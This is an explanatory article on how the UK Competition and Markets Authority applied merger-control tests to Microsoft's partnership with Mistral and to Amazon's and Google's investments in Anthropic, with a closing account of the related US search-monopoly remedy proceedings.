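# UK merger review of the Amazon and Google investments in Anthropic

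## The UK merger test and the Microsoft–Mistral decision

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) reviews mergers in the United Kingdom. In 2024 it examined three partnerships between a large cloud company and a smaller AI developer: Microsoft's with the French company Mistral AI, and Amazon's and Google's separate partnerships with Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. The CMA had to decide whether each partnership counted in law as a merger, and it decided that none did. Microsoft had not gained enough influence over Mistral, nor had Google over Anthropic, and Amazon's deal fell below the size thresholds in the legislation. All three cases ended at that stage, so the CMA never ruled on whether any of the partnerships harmed competition.

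The deals have a similar structure. Training and running a large AI model takes many specialised chips and a lot of data-centre capacity, together known as compute, which most developers rent from cloud companies. A cloud company that invests in a developer is therefore often its supplier too, and may also distribute its models to business customers. Merger rules are simplest to apply when one company buys most of another's shares. In early 2024 it was much less clear how they applied to an investor with a small holding and a supply contract.

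### Why the CMA looked at AI partnerships

The CMA began studying foundation models in May 2023. These are large models, such as Claude or Google's Gemini, on which developers can build many different products. In a press release of 11 April 2024, the CMA's chief executive, Sarah Cardell, said the agency had been "curious" when it started this work but now had "real concerns."

*AI Foundation Models* (2024), a short update paper that the CMA published the same day, set out the concerns. Firms that controlled inputs such as compute might withhold them from rivals. Big technology companies might use their existing products to steer customers towards particular models. Partnerships might extend the market power those companies already had. The CMA reported an "interconnected web" of more than 90 partnerships and investments involving Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and the chipmaker Nvidia.

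That number includes both investments of several billion dollars and agreements to list a model in a cloud catalogue. The CMA's *AI Foundation Models technical update report* (2024), published five days later, explains that the authority used public sources going back to 2019 and counted any relationship that either company had publicly described as a partnership. The report also notes that most of the partnerships did not appear to involve a stake of 50% or more. This matters more for merger control than the total, because it is often uncertain whether the CMA has any power to act below that level.

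The CMA accepted that such partnerships can help competition and that an independent developer may not succeed without one. It also suspected that companies might have structured some of them to avoid the merger rules. In response, it opened more merger reviews, partly to find out which kinds of partnership the rules covered. It acknowledged in advance that some harmful partnerships might fall outside merger control. The CMA was already looking at Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI when it turned to the one with Mistral.

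### The test for a relevant merger situation

Under section 22 of the *Enterprise Act 2002*, the CMA must normally refer a completed merger for an in-depth Phase 2 investigation if it believes that a "relevant merger situation" exists and that this situation has substantially lessened competition in a UK market or may be expected to do so. The CMA makes that decision at the end of a shorter review, Phase 1. The standard of proof at Phase 1 is low. The CMA need only believe that each condition "is or may be the case", which it interprets, for harm to competition, as a realistic prospect. At Phase 2, a group of independent panel members decides whether such harm is more likely than not.

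A deal is a relevant merger situation if it involves a change of control, meets a minimum size and falls within a time limit.

The control part of the test is met when two enterprises have "ceased to be distinct", meaning that they have come under common ownership or common control. An enterprise can be almost any kind of business activity. The law recognises three levels of control. The highest is a controlling interest, which is legal control and ordinarily means a majority of the votes. The next is de facto control, where an investor controls a company's policy in practice without holding a majority. The lowest is material influence, where the investor can materially influence policy but cannot dictate it. Under section 26 of the *Enterprise Act 2002*, the CMA may treat an investor with material influence as having control. A later move to a higher level can count as a new merger, so an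 investor that builds its position in stages may face more than one review.

"Policy" here means the management of the business, including its strategic direction and its ability to define and achieve its commercial objectives. The usual starting point is the size of the shareholding. According to the CMA's *Mergers* (2023), a consultation draft of guidance finalised in April 2024, a holding of more than 25% of the votes is likely to confer material influence. It generally lets the holder block special resolutions, the major company decisions that need a three-quarters majority. Smaller holdings are less likely to be enough, and the CMA has rarely found material influence below 15%. It may still examine a holding below 15% if something else points to influence, such as a board seat, special veto rights, a supply contract or the target's financial dependence on the investor. The CMA looks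 at the whole relationship, and at its commercial substance more than its legal form.

A deal can be large enough in two ways. Under the turnover test, as it stood in 2024, the target's UK turnover had to exceed £70 million (Parliament changed the thresholds from 2025). Under the share of supply test, the parties together had to supply or acquire at least a quarter of some kind of goods or services in the UK, or in a substantial part of it, and the deal had to add to that share. This addition is called the increment. For example, if a company that supplies 30% of a service buys one that supplies 1%, the deal meets the share of supply test because the combined share rises to 31%. It would not meet the test if the target supplied none of that service, however large the buyer was.

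Under this test, the CMA has considerable discretion over what counts as a distinct kind of goods or services and whether to measure shares by value, cost, price, quantity, capacity, number of workers or something else. But the merger must increase the share, so the two businesses must overlap to some extent.

The CMA can refer a completed merger only within four months of completion. But if the parties completed it without telling the CMA and without making the facts public, the four months run from the day when the material facts become public or reach the CMA, whichever comes first. The CMA and the parties can agree to add up to 20 days. The CMA can also extend the period on its own, for instance when a party fails to answer a formal demand for information.

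If a deal lacks any one of these elements, the CMA has no jurisdiction and closes the case without considering competition. A decision that a partnership is not a relevant merger situation therefore does not imply that the partnership is harmless. The CMA also does not have to assess the remaining elements once it finds one missing. In the Microsoft–Mistral case, it found that the control element was missing and did not publish a view on size.

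### Microsoft's deal with Mistral

Mistral was founded in April 2023 and soon released several models, some of them open for anyone to use. On 26 February 2024 it announced Mistral Large, its most advanced model at the time, with Microsoft's cloud platform Azure as the model's first outside distributor. Three days later the CMA's mergers intelligence committee asked Microsoft for information about the partnership.

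The CMA's case page, *Microsoft / Mistral AI partnership merger inquiry* (2024), shows that the CMA invited public comments from 24 April to 9 May, opened a Phase 1 inquiry on 16 May and closed it the next day. It had done most of the work beforehand, through letters and information requests to both companies in March and April. Phase 1 would ordinarily have run until 12 July. However, the CMA noted when it opened the inquiry that the four-month limit, even after an extension, would expire on 4 July, so the earlier date became the deadline.

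In the decision itself, the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with Mistral AI* (2024), the authority divided the deal into four parts:

- Mistral committed itself to using Azure's computing infrastructure for a number of years.
- Mistral also undertook to make its flagship commercial models available on Azure.
- Microsoft invested €15 million in convertible bonds, a form of debt that would turn into shares if Mistral held another funding round.
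- The two companies might later collaborate on research and development, including models for particular industries and work for the European public sector.

The CMA removed the amounts and durations of the compute and distribution commitments from the published text, at the companies' request.

Votes and board seats gave it little trouble. Microsoft did not yet own any shares in Mistral, so the CMA considered what it would own if the bonds converted. Mistral's latest funding round, in December 2023, had valued the company at about $2 billion, and €15 million was worth roughly $16 million at the time:

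$16 million ÷ $2,000 million = 0.008, or 0.8%

The CMA put Microsoft's stake in Mistral at less than 1%. The exact conversion terms make little difference, because Mistral's valuation would have had to fall to $1.6 billion for the stake to reach 1%. At a $2 billion valuation, a 15% stake would have cost about $300 million, nearly nineteen times what Microsoft invested.

Nothing else gave Microsoft more influence than the size of its investment would suggest. It could not block special resolutions, and it had no special voting or veto rights and no board seat. Other shareholders, whose names the CMA withheld, held an absolute majority of the votes. Nvidia had also bought more of the €120 million bond issue than Microsoft had.

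### When a supply contract can confer influence

In assessing the compute commitment, the CMA set out a general principle that an agreement to supply compute to a foundation model developer may, in certain circumstances, give the supplier material influence over the developer. This can happen where the agreement makes the developer dependent on the supplier and that dependency enables the supplier to materially influence the developer's commercial policy.

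Both halves of the principle are necessary, because a developer can rely heavily on one cloud company without that company having any say over what the developer builds, how it sets its prices or where it sells. Lending is a close parallel. Under the CMA's general guidance, a lender may gain material influence if it could threaten to withdraw its loans unless the borrower follows a particular policy. Compute could give a supplier similar leverage, because a developer that loses its chips midway through training a model may be unable to find another supplier at short notice.

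The CMA said it would look for signs of material influence, including exclusivity that locks the developer into a single supplier and terms that compromise the developer's commercial freedom, for example by restricting how it makes money from its intellectual property. It also checked whether Mistral needed Microsoft's consent before taking a given course of action, and how much of Mistral's total compute the contract covered. It applied the same reasoning to distribution, since cloud companies' model catalogues could become an important route to customers. A distribution agreement that creates the same kind of dependency can also confer material influence.

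Mistral was not dependent on Microsoft. Their contract covered a "relatively modest proportion" of the compute Mistral had contracted for. Mistral had used other cloud providers before, and it would get most of its compute elsewhere for nearly all of the Microsoft contract's term. Microsoft had no consent rights that would let it steer Mistral's commercial policy. The distribution agreement was not exclusive, and customers could also get Mistral's models through Amazon's Bedrock service, the data company Snowflake and Mistral's own platform. The CMA thought the research collaboration was unlikely to give Microsoft material influence, but the explanation is missing from the public text.

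The CMA considered these sources of influence both separately and together, and concluded that Microsoft had not acquired material influence over Mistral. The two enterprises had therefore not ceased to be distinct, and the CMA had no jurisdiction over the partnership "in its current form", which leaves room for another review if the terms change. The CMA also thought the compute and distribution contracts were each unlikely to create a dependency "in the absence of other factors conferring influence". The same contracts might lead to a different conclusion if combined with a larger shareholding or a board seat.

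It is harder to say where the threshold for material influence lies. The public text has no figure for Mistral's reliance on Azure, so another developer cannot tell whether "relatively modest" means a tenth of its compute or a third. Microsoft also held less than 1% of Mistral and had no veto rights, and Mistral had several suppliers, so the case was far from any plausible threshold. In *UK CMA Provides First Insights into the Application of UK Merger Control*, the law firm Morrison Foerster described the general UK rules as reaching companies that hold no shares in the other business, if a commercial agreement gives them a way to influence its key decisions. The CMA's principle for compute contracts fits that description, but the Mistral decision is not an example of such a case because the CMA did not find material influence.

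### The objection that a partnership is not a merger

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank, argued that the CMA should not have been involved at all. Its response to the call for views, *Comments to the Competition and Markets Authority Regarding the Microsoft-Mistral AI Partnership*, said that Microsoft had no corporate control over Mistral. The companies kept separate governance and operations, and ITIF argued that their strategic collaboration lacked the integration of two businesses that it considered essential to a merger. It also considered a stake below 1% too small to matter. ITIF added that the partnership helped competition, because customers could try more models on Azure and Mistral, a small company, gained a worldwide sales channel. Since neither company was British, it thought the CMA should leave any investigation to American or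 French regulators.

The CMA reached the result ITIF wanted, based partly on facts ITIF had cited, including the very small stake and the availability of Mistral's models through other companies. But ITIF's legal argument fails. It treated the requirement that enterprises cease to be distinct as a matter of corporate control and integrated operations, when under the statutory definition material influence is enough. For example, a developer might have to buy all its compute from one investor and need that investor's consent to license its models. If the two companies had separate boards and offices, ITIF's argument would put the deal outside merger law, but it might well fall inside under the CMA's dependency principle.

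The point about nationality is also legally weak, because the size thresholds depend on turnover or supply in the UK, not on where the companies have their headquarters. ITIF may have had a better policy argument, since it was asking the CMA to hold back where it saw no clear effect on the UK market. Once the CMA found that it lacked jurisdiction, it did not need to address that argument or the claim that the partnership was good for competition.

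ITIF made a stronger argument when it warned that intervention could discourage useful partnerships. Technology companies routinely depend on one another's platforms, and if every such dependency counted as control, ordinary supply contracts would become mergers. The CMA's principle excludes most of them, because the supplier must also be able to influence commercial policy. But it includes no number or worked example to show which dependencies would count, and a company negotiating a large compute contract in 2024 had reason to want one. The CMA has since tried to be more specific. The law firm Macfarlanes reported in *CMA follows through on 4Ps promises with proposed amendments to mergers guidance* that the CMA's 2025 draft guidance listed, as one possible source of material influence, a contract that obliges a company to get a large proportion of an important input from its investor.

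## Why Amazon's investment in Anthropic fell below the size thresholds

Amazon invested $4 billion in Anthropic in 2023 and 2024, about 250 times what Microsoft had invested in Mistral. The CMA closed this case too, but on different grounds. It did not decide whether Amazon had gained material influence over Anthropic, because the deal met neither size test and was therefore outside its jurisdiction either way.

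### The terms of the deal

Amazon invested $1.25 billion in Anthropic in September 2023 and $2.75 billion in March 2024. The CMA's full decision, *Amazon.com Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), records that the investment was made through two convertible notes, which could turn into non-voting shares in certain circumstances. Such shares carry a financial interest in a company but generally no vote, so even a large holding would not ordinarily let Amazon block a special resolution. Any influence Amazon had over Anthropic therefore had to come from other parts of the arrangement.

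Several of those parts concerned computing. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, became Anthropic's primary cloud provider for certain workloads. Anthropic would build, train and deploy future models on Amazon's own AI chips, Trainium and Inferentia, and work with Amazon on later versions of the chips. Anthropic also committed long-term to offering its models on Bedrock, AWS's service for providing models to business customers, and licensed them to Amazon for use in Amazon's own services. The supply, distribution and licensing arrangements were non-exclusive, and customers could also get Claude through Google Cloud.

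Amazon had some further rights, which it disclosed to the CMA on 18 April 2024 in reply to an enquiry letter. It could consult with Anthropic's management, advise them on significant business issues, and raise its concerns about such issues with Anthropic. The CMA's summary of the decision, issued in September, also mentions a right of first notification if control of Anthropic might change hands, with a set time to make a counteroffer. The CMA deleted those words from the same sentence in the full text, which it published in October. As the summary describes it, the right gives Amazon a chance to keep Anthropic away from a competitor, but it is not a veto, because Anthropic could still choose another buyer.

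### How the review ran

The CMA wrote to both companies on 8 April 2024 and took public comments from 24 April to 9 May, the same dates as for Mistral. It sent Anthropic a formal demand for information at the end of May. It opened Phase 1 by notice on 8 August 2024, with a deadline of 4 October. The CMA reached its decision on 27 September and published the full text on 17 October.

The formal inquiry into Amazon's investment took seven weeks, compared with one day for Microsoft and Mistral. The CMA had selected the deal because its mergers intelligence staff saw a reasonable chance that it would qualify for an in-depth investigation. Its decision did not discuss the four-month time limit, which would have expired in July without an extension if counted from the March payment. The CMA did not need to address the limit because the deal fell below the size thresholds.

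### The two size tests

Amazon's investment did not meet the turnover test because Anthropic's UK turnover in its last financial year did not exceed £70 million. The test counts only the turnover of the business that the investor is acquiring, so Amazon's own turnover, $575 billion worldwide in 2023, and the size of its investment were irrelevant. An AI developer can raise billions of dollars on its prospects while its sales in any one country are still small. Under its current guidance, the CMA normally relies on the target's latest published accounts, which can quickly go out of date when a company is growing fast.

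For the share of supply test, Amazon and Anthropic told the CMA that they did not have a 25% share in the UK. Using information from the two companies and third parties, the CMA considered various descriptions of the goods and services that both companies supplied, and various ways of measuring shares. It found no basis on which the deal met the test. It did not publish the descriptions or the shares it calculated, so outsiders cannot tell how far below 25% the companies were.

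That the CMA found no basis is still informative, because it can be inventive with this test. When the drug company Roche bought Spark Therapeutics, for example, the CMA measured the companies' shares by number of employees and, alternatively, by number of patents.

The most obvious overlap between Amazon and Anthropic was in foundation models, where Amazon had the Titan family and Anthropic had Claude. CCIA, a technology trade association that responded to the CMA's call for comments, doubted that the two together came close to 25% by revenue, number of users or computing inputs. It noted that there were more than 300 foundation models. The count alone is weak evidence, because a few developers could still make most of the sales, but the CMA reached the same conclusion from its own search.

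Some accounts of the outcome are wrong. The headline of a PYMNTS news report, *UK’s CMA Decides Amazon-Anthropic Partnership Won’t Lessen Competition in AI*, describes a finding the CMA never made. CRA, the consultancy that gave Amazon its estimates of supply shares, wrote in *CMA clears Amazon’s partnership with Anthropic after phase 1 review* that the share of supply test "was passed", but the case ended because the deal did not meet that test. CRA also assessed how the partnership affected competition, a question on which the CMA reached no conclusion.

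### Why AWS's share of the cloud market was not enough

Amazon was much bigger in cloud computing than in models. The CMA's *Summary of provisional decision* (2025), from a separate investigation into cloud services, put AWS's share of UK cloud infrastructure (rented processing, storage and networking) at 40% to 50% in 2023. That is far above the 25% threshold, but Anthropic rented cloud capacity and did not sell it, so the deal added no increment to AWS's share.

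The Competition Appeal Tribunal, which hears challenges to CMA decisions, held in a 2021 case brought by the travel technology company Sabre that the increment has no minimum size. But the CMA explains in its guidance that a purely vertical deal, in which one business supplies the other and their activities do not overlap, cannot meet the share of supply test because it has no increment. The CMA's difficulty was that Amazon and Anthropic overlapped in models, but the large market share was in a different activity.

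The CMA could in theory have defined a category broad enough to include both AWS's servers and Anthropic's models, such as all computing services sold over the internet. Anthropic would then have added to AWS's share. However, under the current guidance the category must be reasonable and relevant to a possible competition concern, and the CMA asks whether the two businesses' activities have enough functions in common. Renting out servers and selling access to a language model have few functions in common. The CMA has not said whether it considered a category this broad.

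CCIA had predicted this part of the outcome. It accepted that AWS might have more than 25% of public cloud services, but said that Anthropic added nothing to that share and was not a plausible future cloud provider. The result shows a weakness in the 2024 rules. One of the CMA's main worries about AI partnerships was that firms controlling compute might use it against rivals in other markets, a risk that arises mostly from vertical relationships. If the developer's UK sales were still low, the CMA could examine such a relationship only if the two companies also overlapped enough in the supply of something else.

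### Material influence, left undecided

The CMA repeated its dependency principle from the Mistral case and added that the deal's other agreements and rights, including Amazon's rights to consult and advise, were "in principle capable of contributing to a finding of material influence". The CMA had not needed to consider this point before because Microsoft had no comparable rights over Mistral. The cautious wording does not imply that Amazon had influence, but it does mean that an investor cannot assume it is outside merger control just because it has no votes or board seat.

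Amazon consistently denied that it had acquired material influence. CCIA agreed, arguing that Amazon held a minority stake and that the non-exclusive deal left Anthropic free to work with other partners. CCIA wanted a "bright line" between real acquisitions of influence and non-controlling investments. It said the CMA would depart from its own guidance by pursuing an investor with no objective sign of influence, such as a majority of the equity, board seats or veto rights.

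The lack of exclusivity is good evidence for Amazon's side, as it had been for Microsoft's, although a non-exclusive contract can still cover most of what a developer buys. But CCIA was assessing the partnership "as announced thus far", whereas the CMA also had Amazon's account of its consultation rights. CCIA's examples of influence are also narrower than the guidance, under which a contract that creates dependency may count.

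The public cannot check how much of Anthropic's compute came from AWS in 2023, because the CMA deleted the percentage at the companies' request. In the Mistral decision, the CMA had described the corresponding proportion as relatively modest, but it gave no such description for Anthropic. The 2023 figure would be an imperfect guide anyway, since the partnership began only in September of that year. The CMA also deleted Anthropic's UK and worldwide turnover, some details of the notes, some of the business issues on which Amazon could consult, and a further right or set of rights that it listed separately.

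The CMA's later guidance makes Amazon's consultation rights look more significant. The CMA now says that an investor with no formal governance rights may still be able to influence a developer's commercial policy, for example through regular engagement with senior management, if the developer depends heavily enough on the investor's money. Amazon had a contractual right to that sort of engagement. It is less clear whether Anthropic depended on Amazon's money to that extent, since it had also raised capital from Google's parent company, Alphabet, and from venture investors.

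Others disagreed about whether the CMA should be reviewing these deals at all. CCIA warned that a long review could delay money Anthropic needed to compete with larger developers, and that the CMA could hardly run a merger case for each of the 90 or more partnerships it had counted. It preferred market-wide studies and rules on conduct. Article 19 (2024), a freedom of expression campaign group, argued for acting early. It said Google had used partnerships to defend a search monopoly that would now be difficult and expensive to unwind. The CMA did not have to choose between these arguments because Amazon's investment fell below the size thresholds.

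### The same deal under the 2025 thresholds

The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 raised the turnover threshold from £70 million to £100 million and added a third size test, which the CMA calls the hybrid test. These changes came into force on 1 January 2025, about three months after the decision.

The hybrid test, now in section 23 of the Enterprise Act, has three conditions. One business must supply or acquire at least 33% of some kind of goods or services in the UK or a substantial part of it, and must also have a UK turnover above £350 million. The other business needs only a connection with the UK, such as supplying customers there. The deal does not have to increase anyone's share, so the test can apply to a supplier that invests in its customer.

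These rules do not apply to Amazon's original investment. According to the CMA's *Mergers guidance on jurisdiction and procedure* (2025), they cover a completed merger only if it was completed on or after 1 January 2025. The CMA has therefore never tested the 2023–24 deal against them, and the last column of this table is an inference from figures the CMA published for other purposes.

| Test | Threshold in 2024 | Threshold from January 2025 | Likely result for the 2023–24 deal under the 2025 rules |
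|---|---|---|---|
| Turnover | Target's UK turnover above £70 million | Above £100 million | Not met |
| Share of supply | Combined share of at least 25%, with an increment | The same, and at least one business has UK turnover above £10 million | Not met |
| Hybrid | None | One business has a 33% share and UK turnover above £350 million, and the other has a UK connection | Probably met |

The first two results follow from the 2024 decision, because UK turnover below £70 million is also below £100 million and the 25% requirement has not changed.

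Two of the three hybrid conditions are easy to satisfy. The CMA estimated that UK customers spent £9 billion on cloud services in 2023 and that AWS had 30% to 40% of the market across infrastructure and the development platforms built on it. Taking the bottom of that range:

30% × £9 billion = £2.7 billion

That figure is more than seven times the £350 million threshold, even excluding Amazon's retail sales. The CMA also recorded that part of Anthropic's 2023 turnover came from the UK, which makes Anthropic's UK connection clear enough.

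The 33% condition is less certain. AWS's share of UK infrastructure services was at least 40% in 2023, the last full year before the CMA's decision, according to provisional figures. But the CMA's *Summary of final decision* (2025) put the share at 30% to 40% for 2024, so it could have been above or below 33%. The CMA had also defined the market as the UK and the European Economic Area together, whereas the hybrid test concerns the UK.

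Amazon could also object that these are the wrong services. The infrastructure shares in the provisional findings are for standard computing, and the CMA treats accelerated computing, which runs on specialised chips and is used by AI developers, as a separate market. It found that AWS had a strong position in that market but gave no percentage in its summary. However, under the guidance on the hybrid test, the CMA may rely on services in the same portfolio as the target's products, and AWS sells access to Claude alongside its standard cloud services. In 2025 the CMA thought that demand for AI models did not yet bring in much other cloud business, though it expected the effect to grow.

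The CMA has discretion over descriptions and measures, so it would probably have found a basis for a 33% share, and it could not then have closed the inquiry on size. The law firm Davis Polk reports that the CMA's mergers intelligence committee is considering whether deals meet the hybrid test. If a deal like Amazon's met that test, the CMA would have to decide whether consultation rights and a large compute contract amount to material influence. It would consider harm to competition only if they did.

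## Why Google was found not to have material influence over Anthropic

Google's partnership with Anthropic looked much like Amazon's. It combined non-voting investments with a cloud contract and a right to consult Anthropic's management. The CMA had left open whether Amazon had material influence over Anthropic, but it found that Google did not.

### The deal and the side letter

According to the CMA's full decision, *Alphabet Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), Google bought non-voting shares in Anthropic on several occasions and lent it money through a series of convertible notes. Like Amazon's notes, these could convert only into non-voting shares.

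Alongside the investments, Google and Anthropic had two non-exclusive commercial agreements. Under the first, Google supplied compute, including its own AI chips (TPUs) and chips from other makers such as Nvidia, and Anthropic committed to buying a set amount. Under the second, signed in March 2024, Google distributed Claude through Vertex AI, its service for giving business customers access to models.

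Google also had a side letter, a separate agreement that gives one investor rights beyond those attached to its shares. The companies signed the first version in October 2022 and the latest in August 2024. The letter allowed Google to consult with Anthropic's management and advise them on significant business issues. The CMA listed two more items alongside these rights but redacted both from the public text.

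The CMA first learned of these rights on 18 April 2024 through its inquiry into Amazon, which disclosed its own consultation rights the same day.

### The timetable and the four-month limit

The CMA sent Google an enquiry letter on 13 June 2024. According to its case page, *Alphabet Inc. (Google LLC) / Anthropic merger inquiry* (2024), the CMA took public comments from 30 July to 13 August, opened Phase 1 on 24 October, announced its decision on 19 November and published the full text on 24 December. The companies therefore signed the last version of the side letter while the CMA was asking them questions.

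That date may have mattered for the four-month time limit. If the limit ran from 18 April, when the CMA learned of the side letter, it would have expired in mid-August, about two months before Phase 1 opened, unless something extended it. If it ran from the August revision, it would have expired in December.

The law firm Weil inferred that the CMA had used the revised letter to restart the time limit, even though the press had widely reported Google's investments and cloud agreement in 2023. It warned that other partnerships could face late reviews in the same way. Weil's inference would explain the dates, but the CMA did not confirm it. The CMA set out the time limit in its decision but made no finding on it, and did not need to after finding no change of control.

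Google had no votes and no directors, so the consultation rights in its side letter were among the few things that might have given it influence as an investor. Weil's comment that the letter's contents seemed immaterial to the outcome therefore goes too far.

### Votes, directors and consultation rights

The CMA first considered Google's position as a shareholder. Google held a minority stake with no votes, and converting its notes would not change that. It also had no right to appoint anyone to Anthropic's board.

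Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust was another possible route to influence over its board. The trust is an independent body of trustees with no financial interest in the company. Their role is to help keep its governance in line with its mission of developing advanced AI that benefits humanity in the long run. Through a special class of shares, the trust can elect and remove a set number of directors, and that number was due to rise. An investor with influence over the trustees could therefore affect who sits on the board without having any votes of its own.

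Anthropic told the CMA that, to its knowledge, no trustee worked or had previously worked at Google. That rules out employment, the most obvious link, but only on Anthropic's own account. The CMA redacted the next two statements, which may deal with other connections. It also did not say in the public text whether the trust makes Anthropic harder for any investor to influence. The trust plausibly does, since trustees with no financial stake in the company choose some of its directors.

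The CMA then asked whether Google had more influence than a non-voting minority stake would suggest. As in the Amazon decision, it accepted that consultation rights could in principle give an investor influence. But other investors had the same or similar rights, and their interests would not necessarily match Google's. The CMA redacted these investors' names, but Amazon was presumably one of them. The CMA concluded that Google was unlikely to have material influence through consultation alone, and it found no evidence that Anthropic deferred to Google's interests in practice.

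The fact that other investors held similar rights is persuasive evidence against Google's influence when the investors disagree. If Google advised Anthropic to favour Vertex AI over Amazon's Bedrock, Amazon would presumably advise the opposite, and management could do as it liked. But Google and Amazon both sell compute, and both might prefer that Anthropic never build its own data centres. In that case, a second investor with the same rights would add to the pressure. The CMA called the existence of similar rights "not determinative."

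The CMA also considered whether Google's expertise gave it influence over Anthropic. Under the CMA's guidance, managers and other shareholders may give an investor's views extra weight because of its standing in the industry, and Google had a strong position throughout the supply chain for foundation models. However, the CMA noted that Amazon and other investors also had considerable expertise. It found no indication in the internal documents it reviewed that Google was trying to steer Anthropic's commercial policy, or that Anthropic or its shareholders gave Google's opinions particular weight. The CMA redacted a third point in this part of its analysis in full.

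### Compute, distribution and funding

On supply, the CMA applied the dependency principle from the Mistral case. It observed that Anthropic seemed to have arranged its contracts to avoid depending on a single supplier. Amazon was its primary cloud provider, and Google also supplied compute. Customers could get Claude through Bedrock or from Anthropic directly, and Anthropic had kept raising money from a range of investors.

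However, a second supplier helps only if it can replace the first. A developer that gets 60% of its compute from one cloud company and 40% from another would lose 40% of its capacity if the smaller supplier stopped, unless the larger one had enough spare chips and the developer could move its work onto them quickly. When chips are scarce, a threat to stop from either supplier could be serious, and the developer would depend on both.

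The CMA said in its decision that a lack of exclusivity "is not in itself a bar" to a finding of material influence, and that it could make that finding about either supplier or both. The existence of a second supplier therefore could not settle the case. Weil described the CMA as concentrating in particular on the non-exclusive contracts, which is a fair account of part of the reasoning but omits this qualification.

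The CMA therefore also relied on evidence about whether Google's role as a supplier and funder let it influence Anthropic's commercial decisions. None of the agreements required Anthropic to get Google's consent to a course of action. The internal documents showed a lot of contact between the companies, but most of it was technical and about running the compute and distribution agreements. The CMA found no other source of influence in the contracts or the documents.

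The CMA did not believe that Google may have gained material influence over Anthropic, even at the low Phase 1 standard and after reading what it called a significant volume of documents. This is fairly strong evidence that Google did not gain such influence.

The legal test concerns what Google could do, and the documents are better evidence of what it had done. An investor may be able to influence a company without saying anything if managers already know which plans it would dislike. The CMA recognised this problem in a footnote to its decision, where it noted that it may consider whether fear of conflict with an investor would make a company less willing to pursue a strategy. Such caution might not appear in emails about chip deliveries. The public text does not explain how the CMA tested for it, beyond Anthropic's statement that it does not base its commercial strategy on its investors'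 business interests.

### What outsiders can check

Joel Bamford, the CMA's executive director of mergers, said that the decision "provides greater clarity for businesses and their investors," the East Anglian Daily Times reported. The decision does make clear that the CMA will look at side letters, who chooses the directors and whether other investors have the same rights.

Readers of the published decision cannot learn much about quantities. At the companies' request, the CMA removed the size of Google's stake, the sums it had invested, the size and length of the compute commitment, and the share of Anthropic's compute that came from Google. Amazon's share is also missing, so readers cannot use it to work out Google's. Amazon was described as Anthropic's primary cloud provider, which suggests that Google supplied less, but Google's share could have been a tenth of the total or nearly half.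 The removed figures were also for 2023, while the CMA made its decision in November 2024.

Outsiders can therefore follow the argument but cannot test its most important factual step, that Anthropic was not dependent on Google. The decision is also of little use as a benchmark. A similar developer, with two cloud suppliers and no outside consent rights, cannot tell whether it relies on its smaller supplier more heavily than Anthropic did.

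### Share of supply, left undecided

The CMA found no material influence, so it did not need to decide whether the deal was large enough to review. It did find that Anthropic's UK turnover was still no more than £70 million, which meant the deal could have qualified for review only under the share of supply test. The CMA said only that it had considered that test, including on the basis that Google and Anthropic offered two of the world's leading foundation models.

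| Part of the test | Amazon and Anthropic | Google and Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Material influence | Not decided | Not found |
| Turnover | Not met | Not met |
| Share of supply | Not met | Not decided |
| Four-month limit | Not decided | Not decided |

Google's business overlapped with Anthropic's more than Amazon's did. The CMA noted that Google and Anthropic both developed foundation models, sold access to them and ran chatbots built on them (Gemini and Claude), and that an overlap in AI agents was emerging. Any of these overlaps could have provided the increment that the share of supply test requires.

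Reaching 25% might have been harder. An American court's findings, in the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), include an estimate by OpenAI of market shares in the United States in December 2024. ChatGPT had about 85%, Gemini 7% and Claude 3%:

7% + 3% = 10%

That is well below a quarter. But the estimate came from a competitor and covered another country. A different measure, such as sales of model access to businesses, might also have given a very different result.

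### The American proposal to make Google sell

In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta of the same court ruled that Google had unlawfully maintained monopolies in internet search and in the text advertisements shown with search results. On 20 November 2024, the day after the CMA closed its case, the US Justice Department and a group of states proposed as a remedy that Google give up its stakes in AI rivals, which could have ended its investment in Anthropic.

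The Justice Department's *Executive Summary of Plaintiffs’ Proposed Final Judgment* (2024) describes terms that would bar Google from owning or acquiring any interest in a search competitor or in a rival AI product that answers users' queries. Google would also have to disclose the interests it already had and sell them within six months. The summary does not name Anthropic, but "any investment or interest" is broad enough to cover non-voting shares.

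The American plaintiffs reasoned differently from the CMA. They feared that a company part-owned by Google would have less incentive to challenge Google, which could be true even if Google had no votes, directors or consultation rights there. UK merger law does not cover such a financial interest unless the investor also has at least material influence. The plaintiffs could ask for more because they were seeking a remedy for conduct that a court had already found illegal.

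Anthropic objected to a forced sale in February 2025. It told the court that the sale would lower its market value and seriously affect its ability to develop new products, which would strengthen its much larger rivals, according to the law firm Mintz (2025).

Anthropic's account of the damage from a court-ordered sale is compatible with the CMA's finding a few months earlier, although financial dependence can be a source of material influence. Anthropic was describing the sale of a large block of shares against a deadline. The prospect of such damage would give Google leverage only if Google could credibly threaten to sell in the same way, at some loss to itself.

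The plaintiffs dropped the demand on 7 March 2025. In the Justice Department's *Executive Summary of Plaintiffs’ Revised Proposed Final Judgment* (2025), they wrote that evidence gathered since November pointed to a risk of "unintended consequences in the evolving AI space," but they did not describe that evidence. Bloomberg Law's *Google Can Keep Anthropic AI Investment Under Antitrust Plan* (2025) reported that the revised proposal would let Google keep its investment in Anthropic. The plaintiffs were still worried that Google might use its capital to gain influence over AI companies, so they asked for advance notice of future deals instead.

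The revised proposal would have required Google to notify them at least 30 days before acquiring any interest in a company with a generative AI product, or forming or expanding a partnership with one. The main effect would have been to cover deals too small for the ordinary US notification rules, which had a minimum threshold of $126.4 million in 2025.

On 2 September 2025, Judge Mehta of the US District Court for the District of Columbia also rejected a duty to report investments. The court had found Google liable over exclusive distribution agreements, and none of its findings concerned an anticompetitive acquisition or joint venture, so the duty would not fit the violation. He noted in his opinion that Google had invested in Anthropic, but did not rule on whether the investment harmed competition.

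The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025), dated 5 December, runs for six years and mainly governs how Google distributes its products and what search data it must share with competitors. It has no clause on acquisitions or investments, so it neither requires Google to sell its Anthropic shares nor stops it from buying more.

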